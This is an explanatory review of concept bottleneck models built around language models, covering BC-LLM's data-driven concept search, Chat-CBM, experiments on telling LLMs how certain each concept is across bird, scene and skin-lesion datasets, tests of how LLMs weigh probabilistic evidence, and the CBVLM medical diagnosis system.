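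### Letting the data overrule the language model

BC-LLM doesn't start from a fixed list of concepts. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, treat the language model's suggestions as guesses that the data can reject. The model keeps a small set of concepts, often about five, and repeatedly tries to replace one of them:

1. The program removes one concept and splits the training examples at random, for instance into halves.
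2. The language model receives a summary of the first half, made of the short phrases that best predict the answer alongside the remaining concepts. It proposes several replacements, such as "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?".
3. The language model answers these questions for every example.
4. The program compares how well the old and new sets of concepts predict the answers in the second half. In the simplest version, it accepts the new set with probability

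   min(1, P(answers | new set) / P(answers | old set)),

   where both models have already learned from the first half.

The program always accepts a new set of concepts that makes the held-out answers 7 times as probable, but accepts one that makes them a seventh as probable only 14% of the time. Occasionally accepting a worse set lets the search move on from a set that is better only than its close alternatives. The program averages the predictions over the sets it visits, and the share of those sets that contain a concept shows how strongly the data support that concept.

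The split gives the language model only part of the data. If the model had all of it, the formula would treat every proposed concept as already correct and accept it. Without any data, the model would waste many attempts on irrelevant concepts.

Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the search converges to the most predictive concept sets as the data grow, even if the language model's initial guesses are poor. But how predictive a concept is depends on the language model's answers in step 3, so more data can eliminate a useless concept but won't necessarily correct a false label. If the model always labels cardinals as blue-crowned, "blue crown" predicts the species well and can remain in the concept set.

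In the bird tests, GPT-4o-mini had to find concepts that separate the species within each of 37 families, without being told that the classes were bird species. BC-LLM averaged 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.8% for a model that used CUB's human labels and 66.4% for an ordinary network. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so these three are roughly equal. A model that used LF-CBM's 370 suggested concepts, with a language model labeling whether each was present, reached only 55.5%.

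BC-LLM could also represent uncertainty about an unusual input. For a picture of a dog wearing rainbow-coloured wings, the language model assigned "vibrant feathers" a probability of 0.5, with the explanation that the colours were vibrant but the wings had no feathers.

To test whether BC-LLM finds the right concepts, Feng and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from five facts in real clinical notes, such as whether the patient smoked or was retired. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted the outcomes as well as a model given the true concepts. Its results left uncertain which of several wordings of the smoking question to use, which is reasonable because the wordings nearly always have the same answer.

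They also used BC-LLM to improve a hospital's model for predicting which heart-failure patients would be readmitted. Adding four concepts from the notes of 1,000 patients raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.64 (uncertainty range 0.58 to 0.70) on 500 others. Four clinicians rated the concepts' relevance at 2.5 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.1 or less for the other methods' concepts. Some concepts suggested changes the hospital could make, such as ensuring that patients had follow-up appointments.

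## Telling a language model how certain each concept is

Besides proposing and labelling concepts, a language model can replace the class predictor, taking a list of concepts in words and naming the class. An ordinary class predictor receives a number showing how certain each concept is, but a list of words can easily leave out that certainty.

### Choosing the class from a written list

He, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Chat-CBM*, keep the usual concept predictor and give the final choice to a general language model, which they don't train further. On CUB it works like this:

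1. The concept predictor scores all 112 concepts. The program writes out those that score above 0.5, for example "wing color: black".
2. A linear class predictor uses the scores to pick the two most likely species.
3. The language model receives the written concepts, the two names, the typical concepts of each species and a few worked examples.
4. It chooses one of the two species.

With Llama 3 70B as the language model, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 81.5% on CUB and from 92.3% to 96.4% on AwA2. The right species was on the shortlist for only 82.5% of the birds, so the language model almost always chose correctly when the right species was listed. Much of this seems to depend on the lists of typical concepts. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, CUB accuracy was 77.5% with those lists and 65.5% without them. When the lists are provided, the task is close to finding the nearer of two patterns,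 as a CLPC does. A simple program that counted the differences might have done nearly as well, but He and colleagues did not include that comparison.

Users can also correct the language model with information that a fixed class predictor can't take as input. In one example, the model misclassified a crested auklet as a rhinoceros auklet, then changed its answer when a user mentioned a forward-arching feather on the head, a feature not among the 112 concepts. Adding a Wikipedia description of the bird raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 79.7% to 94.5%. But each description was of the correct species with only the name removed, so it nearly gave away the answer.

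The cut-off at 0.5 discards the certainty, so scores of 0.51 and 0.99 become equally definite statements.

### A paired test

In *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh measure how much a language model's answers improve when the prompt includes how certain each concept is. They give the model the same concepts for the same image twice, once with these certainties and once without. Nothing else in the prompt changes, so any difference in the answers comes from the certainties.

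Each prompt describes the task, lists the possible classes and gives the concepts observed in the image. The prompts for birds and scenes also state how common each concept is in each class, while those for skin lesions give general medical background instead. A shortened bird prompt without certainty might look like this:

> Someone saw a bird briefly. Was it a whip-poor-will, a green jay or an ivory gull?
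>
> Brown wings: seen in 57% of whip-poor-wills, 0% of green jays and 0% of ivory gulls.
>
> Yellow breast: seen in 0% of whip-poor-wills, 45% of green jays and 0% of ivory gulls.

The matching prompt adds only the words in brackets:

> Someone saw a bird briefly. Was it a whip-poor-will, a green jay or an ivory gull?
>
> Brown wings (observer: definitely): seen in 57% of whip-poor-wills, 0% of green jays and 0% of ivory gulls.
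>
> Yellow breast (observer: guessing): seen in 0% of whip-poor-wills, 45% of green jays and 0% of ivory gulls.

The percentages come from the paper's sample prompt, but the certainties here are invented. In the first version, the two concepts contradict each other and the choice is nearly a tie. In the second, the whip-poor-will is clearly more likely.

A short calculation shows how much more likely. Suppose that an observer is right with probability q and otherwise reports the feature at some background rate b, whatever the species. If a share s of a species has the feature, the probability of the report is

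q × s + (1 − q) × b.

This example assumes that the two reports are independent, the two species are equally common, b is 10%, and q is 95% for "definitely" and 50% for "guessing". If both reports are definite, the brown wings favour the whip-poor-will over the green jay by 109 to 1, and the yellow breast favours the jay by 87 to 1. Together they favour the whip-poor-will by only 1.3 to 1, a probability of 56%. If the yellow breast is a guess instead, it favours the jay by only 5.5 to 1, and the probability of a whip-poor-will rises to 95%. The real prompts don't give q or b, so the language model has to estimate how much less a guess should count.

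### Three sources of certainty

The tests use concepts and certainties from three different sources:

- On CUB, the concepts are the features that crowdworkers recorded for each photograph, with their own ratings of "guessing", "probably" or "definitely".
- On SUN, a collection of photographs of scenes, a vision-language model called BLIP scores how well each concept, such as "trees", matches the picture. The program keeps the concepts with the highest scores.
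- On Derm7pt's skin lesions, seven small image networks each judge whether one finding, such as irregular streaks, looks suspicious. The certainty is the probability that the network gives to its own answer.

These measures are not interchangeable. A skin classifier's confidence can't fall below 0.5, because it always refers to the more likely of two answers, while a BLIP score can be close to zero for a concept that is still on the list. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, warn that an uncertainty signal can change meaning as it passes between parts of a system. Chatterjee's team deliberately kept each measure in its original form, without calibrating it.

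The crowdworkers' ratings can also be uninformative. In the sample CUB prompt, all 18 features are rated "definitely", including yellow underparts and a brown belly, so the ratings give the language model no basis for weighting one feature more than another.

### Gains from adding the certainty

The table shows macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones. Each cell gives the score without certainty, the score with it, and the gain in percentage points.

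| Test | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 7 species | 0.47 → 0.54 (+7.42) | 0.58 → 0.64 (+5.98) | 0.69 → 0.74 (+4.61) |
| CUB, 8 species | 0.36 → 0.44 (+7.84) | 0.53 → 0.58 (+4.93) | 0.58 → 0.61 (+2.56) |
| CUB, 9 species | 0.34 → 0.38 (+4.53) | 0.49 → 0.51 (+1.95) | 0.56 → 0.61 (+4.36) |
| SUN, 10 concepts | 0.61 → 0.87 (+26.18) | 0.86 → 0.92 (+5.93) | 0.82 → 0.88 (+6.69) |
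| Derm7pt, 7 findings | 0.51 → 0.60 (+9.10) | 0.60 → 0.63 (+2.90) | 0.54 → 0.55 (+0.25) |

Every result in the table improved, but the amounts varied widely. In every test, Qwen3-32B had the lowest score without certainty information and improved the most with it.

The 26-point gain is partly due to a low starting score. On SUN, without certainty scores, adding five weaker concepts to the first five lowered Qwen's score from 0.72 to 0.61. A developer who couldn't give the model certainty scores could have used just the first five concepts. When each model uses the number of concepts that gives its best score, both with and without certainty, the gain is about 15 points for Qwen, 3.5 for Llama and 2.6 for Phi. The SUN test has only 80 photographs, so Phi's gain amounts to about two photographs.

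The Derm7pt scores are low. Tossing a coin for each lesion would give a macro-F1 of about 0.48, so Qwen was barely better than chance before it received the certainties. Certainties can reduce the weight of a doubtful finding but don't correct it, and errors in the findings mattered more than the missing certainties. When the researchers replaced the predicted findings with the true ones, in the same suspicious-or-not form, macro-F1 rose to 0.67 for Qwen, 0.74 for Llama and 0.68 for Phi.

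The wording of the prompt also changed the results. Chatterjee and colleagues tried three versions of the final instruction on Derm7pt. They report that adding uncertainty helped in eight of the nine combinations of model and wording, but they counted a combination as a success if any of three ways of expressing uncertainty helped. With the classifier's confidence alone, as in the main results, macro-F1 rose in six combinations, stayed the same in one and fell in two. For Llama, the effect ranged from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 2.9.

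### Attaching the certainties to the wrong concepts

Adding numbers could change a model's answers even if it made no difference which concept each number belonged to. To check this, the team put the ten SUN concepts for each photograph in random order and shuffled the BLIP scores among them. The first two columns below give the main results, in which the concepts were sorted from highest to lowest score.

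| Model | Sorted, no scores | Sorted, with scores | Random order, no scores | Random order, correct scores | Random order, shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Correct scores beat shuffled ones by 14 to 20 points, which is good evidence that the models connected each score with its concept. But shuffled scores beat no scores by about 7 points for Qwen and 8 for Phi, although they contained no correct information about which concepts to trust. Part of the benefit must therefore have another cause. Perhaps including any scores leads the model to rely on fewer concepts.

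The order of the list mattered at least as much as the scores. Sorting the concepts by certainty, without giving any scores, raised Llama's result from 0.56 to 0.86, while giving the correct scores in random order raised it only to 0.68. Phi showed the same pattern. A model that used the scores properly would give the same answer in any order, because it could work out the ranking from them. For models of this size, it therefore seems sensible to list the most certain concepts first and also state how certain they are.

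### Which concepts to include

A longer list of concepts gives a language model more evidence, but the added concepts can also mislead it. When the SUN list grew from three concepts to ten, 18 answers across the three models changed from right to wrong without BLIP scores, compared with 7 when the scores were included. In the cases where including the scores prevented the error, the added concepts had average scores of only 0.04 to 0.05, so BLIP had detected almost no sign of them in the picture.

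The Derm7pt experiments covered every possible selection of the seven findings. Including certainties in the prompt generally improved results only a little with one finding and more with three or five. For Llama and Phi, the gain shrank again with all seven. Adding findings did not always help, even when the prompt included their certainties. Phi averaged 0.57 with one finding and no certainty, slightly better than its 0.55 with all seven findings and their certainties.

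"Dots and globules" was in the best selection for all three models. It was also the most useful finding for a random forest, a standard statistical model trained on the same task. But some of the best selections included findings that the random forest hardly used. Each selection was the best of 127 candidates, so some findings may be there by chance.

### Better answers without more confidence

Llama became slightly less confident, on average, about the lesions for which telling it how certain each concept was turned a wrong answer into a right one. Chatterjee's team measured the entropy of the probabilities that Llama gave to "malignant" and "non-malignant". For these lesions, average entropy rose from 0.674 to 0.686.

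These figures use natural logarithms, so the maximum is 0.693 instead of 1. An entropy of 0.674 corresponds to a probability of about 60% for the chosen answer, and 0.686 to about 56%. Llama's probabilities were nearly even both before and after the certainties were added, and adding them was enough to change its answer. The answers that changed from right to wrong were just as close to even. A low-entropy answer therefore doesn't show that the model used the certainties well.

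Concept certainty was sometimes a better guide to whether the final answer was right. On SUN, a simple classifier that used only summaries of the BLIP scores separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of about 0.8. The AUC was about 0.63 for Llama on Derm7pt and close to 0.5, or chance, on CUB. The crowdworkers' ratings helped the language models weigh one feature against another, but were little help in identifying which bird classifications needed checking.

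### When the model also sees the picture

The team repeated the test with two vision-language models, which received the image as well as the concepts. On CUB, adding how certain each concept was changed macro-F1 by between −0.06 and +2.07 points. On SUN, both models had perfect scores without it. On Derm7pt with all seven findings, both gained just under 2 points, but with an alternative wording one gained 9.3 and the other lost 1.9.

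Smaller gains make sense, because a model that is given the picture depends less on someone's guess about the colour of the bird's breast. But these systems are not concept bottlenecks as Koh and colleagues defined them, because the model can classify the picture without using the concepts.

The tests were also small. The bird experiments used 7 to 9 of CUB's 200 species, starting with three that look very different and adding more similar ones. The scene experiments used 20 photographs of each of four types of place (parks, office cubicles, supermarkets and coffee shops). All five models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, making them far smaller than the strongest models of late 2026, and the team turned off Qwen3-32B's optional reasoning mode.

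### Do language models weigh probabilities correctly?

A higher score shows that information about certainty is useful, but the model may still give it the wrong weight. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested the weighting directly with puzzles that have an exact answer. In each puzzle, a claim is either true or false, and two sources each send three reports about it. Each report is right 65% of the time, but reports from the same source may share its mistakes. The prompt states all the relevant probabilities, including how strongly the reports depend on one another.

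Suppose that the two possibilities start out equally likely and that three reports from one source agree. If their errors are independent, the odds in favour are

(0.65/0.35)³ = 6.4,

which is a probability of 86%. If the reports are copies of one another, they count as a single report and the probability is only 65%. At an intermediate level of dependence, where the three are worth 1.7 independent reports, it is 74%.

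Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but one or two of 2,976 puzzles. Smaller models running without reasoning did much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight. It treated three copies of the same report as worth 2.9 independent reports instead of one, which would turn the 65% into about 86%. GPT-6 Luna gave reports too little weight and often just repeated the starting probability. Two open models with 27 and 32 billion parameters, the closest in size to the larger models in Chatterjee's tests, also overcounted copies.

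Bird concepts raise the same problem. A brown nape, a brown belly and brown feathers under the tail often occur together, so three "definite" reports of brown may provide little more evidence than one. Chatterjee's prompts give the certainty of each concept but not how the concepts are related, so even perfect arithmetic would not determine how much to discount the overlapping reports.

A general instruction to discount related evidence can make a model's answers worse. When Shao and colleagues told the models to count each source only once, the accurate models followed the instruction and did worse wherever the extra reports contained new information. Luna's answers improved on the puzzles with independent reports, even though it mostly failed to follow the instruction. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) makes a similar but more general point that relying more strongly on signs of reliability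 doesn't necessarily improve decisions.

Words are also harder for a language model to use accurately than numbers. In another test, Shao's team described the dependence between reports with one of four verbal levels instead of exact figures. Opus then matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 puzzles and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 when given the figures. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because the verbal levels did not determine a single right answer, just as "probably" does not on CUB.

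Sometimes nobody states the reliability at all, and a model has to infer it from the evidence. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, asked nine models to estimate quantities such as the position of a mark on a line from text, an image or both. If the errors of the two estimates are independent and have variances σ²_text and σ²_image, the best weight for the text is

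(1/σ²_text) / (1/σ²_text + 1/σ²_image).

If the image estimate has four times the variance of the text estimate, for instance, the text should get 80% of the weight. GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect with text alone but combined it inefficiently with the images. These models are now more than a year old, but the result is a reason to test a system's handling of doubtful evidence separately from its accuracy.

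### Medical systems that predict concepts first

Doctors often need reasons for a diagnosis, and hospitals rarely have enough labelled images to train a new model for every disease. *CBVLM* (Patrício, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses an existing vision-language model to predict both the concepts and the diagnosis. It first prompts the model about each concept separately, such as whether a lesion has irregular streaks. It then prompts the model for the diagnosis, with the predicted concepts in the prompt. Each prompt can include up to four labelled examples, usually the training images most similar to the new one.

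The table compares CBVLM with a trained concept bottleneck model on Derm7pt, where the task is to tell melanomas from ordinary moles. Balanced accuracy gives each class equal weight, so guessing would score 50% on the diagnosis.

| Model | Diagnosis, balanced accuracy | Concepts, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained concept bottleneck model | 74.0% | 75.7% |
| CBVLM | 85.4% | 70.2% |

CBVLM gave better diagnoses from worse concepts. This was possible because the model also receives the image and the correct diagnoses of similar lesions. The strongest of the 12 models on this dataset was CheXagent, which was developed for chest x-rays, so the similar examples probably accounted for much of the accuracy. Adding concepts to the prompt improved the diagnoses when there were no examples, so the concepts had some effect. But a doctor who reads "irregular streaks, melanoma" still can't tell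 whether the streaks led to the diagnosis.

CBVLM also treats every predicted concept as certain. Patrício and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest asking the model for a confidence score with each answer. Chatterjee's results for vision-language models suggest the benefit might be small. The same model would also produce the scores and the diagnosis, so its mistakes could affect both.

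### Compared with a linear class predictor

Losing the certainty is mainly a problem for systems that turn concepts into words, since a linear class predictor can use the probabilities directly. Chatterjee's paired test measures what a language model gains when it recovers this information. The researchers were not trying to build the most accurate classifier, and their results do not include a trained predictor that uses the same concepts, so they do not show whether the language model would beat one.

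The main advantage of a language model is flexibility. It needs no training on the task, which helps when a hospital has only a few labelled cases. It can also use a finding that someone adds in plain language, while a linear predictor needs new weights for every new concept.

A language model has no concept weights to inspect, whereas a linear predictor makes each concept's contribution clear, as *Explain via Any Concept* (2024) points out. The language model's answer can change with the order of the concepts or the wording of the instruction, and the explanation it writes may not give the real reason for its choice. It is also slower. Chat-CBM took 3.3 seconds per image on average to write a full answer with an 8-billion-parameter model.

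A language model's own knowledge can also help or interfere. If the concept predictor wrongly reports blue wings for a cardinal, a model that has learned that cardinals are red might rightly discount the error, but it might also discount a correct report of an unusual bird. Among the studies that Chatterjee and colleagues review, Ghanbari and Dividino (2026) found that language models resist outside information when they are already confident in an answer, while Huang and colleagues (2025) found that they often rely too much on misleading information. Either tendency could affect how a model uses a list of concepts.

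Researchers could measure the effect of outside knowledge by replacing the species names with invented ones and keeping the table of how common each concept is. A model that relied only on the concepts and the table would make the same choices with either set of names. Chatterjee's prompts use the real names, so the results don't show how much the models had already learned about green jays.
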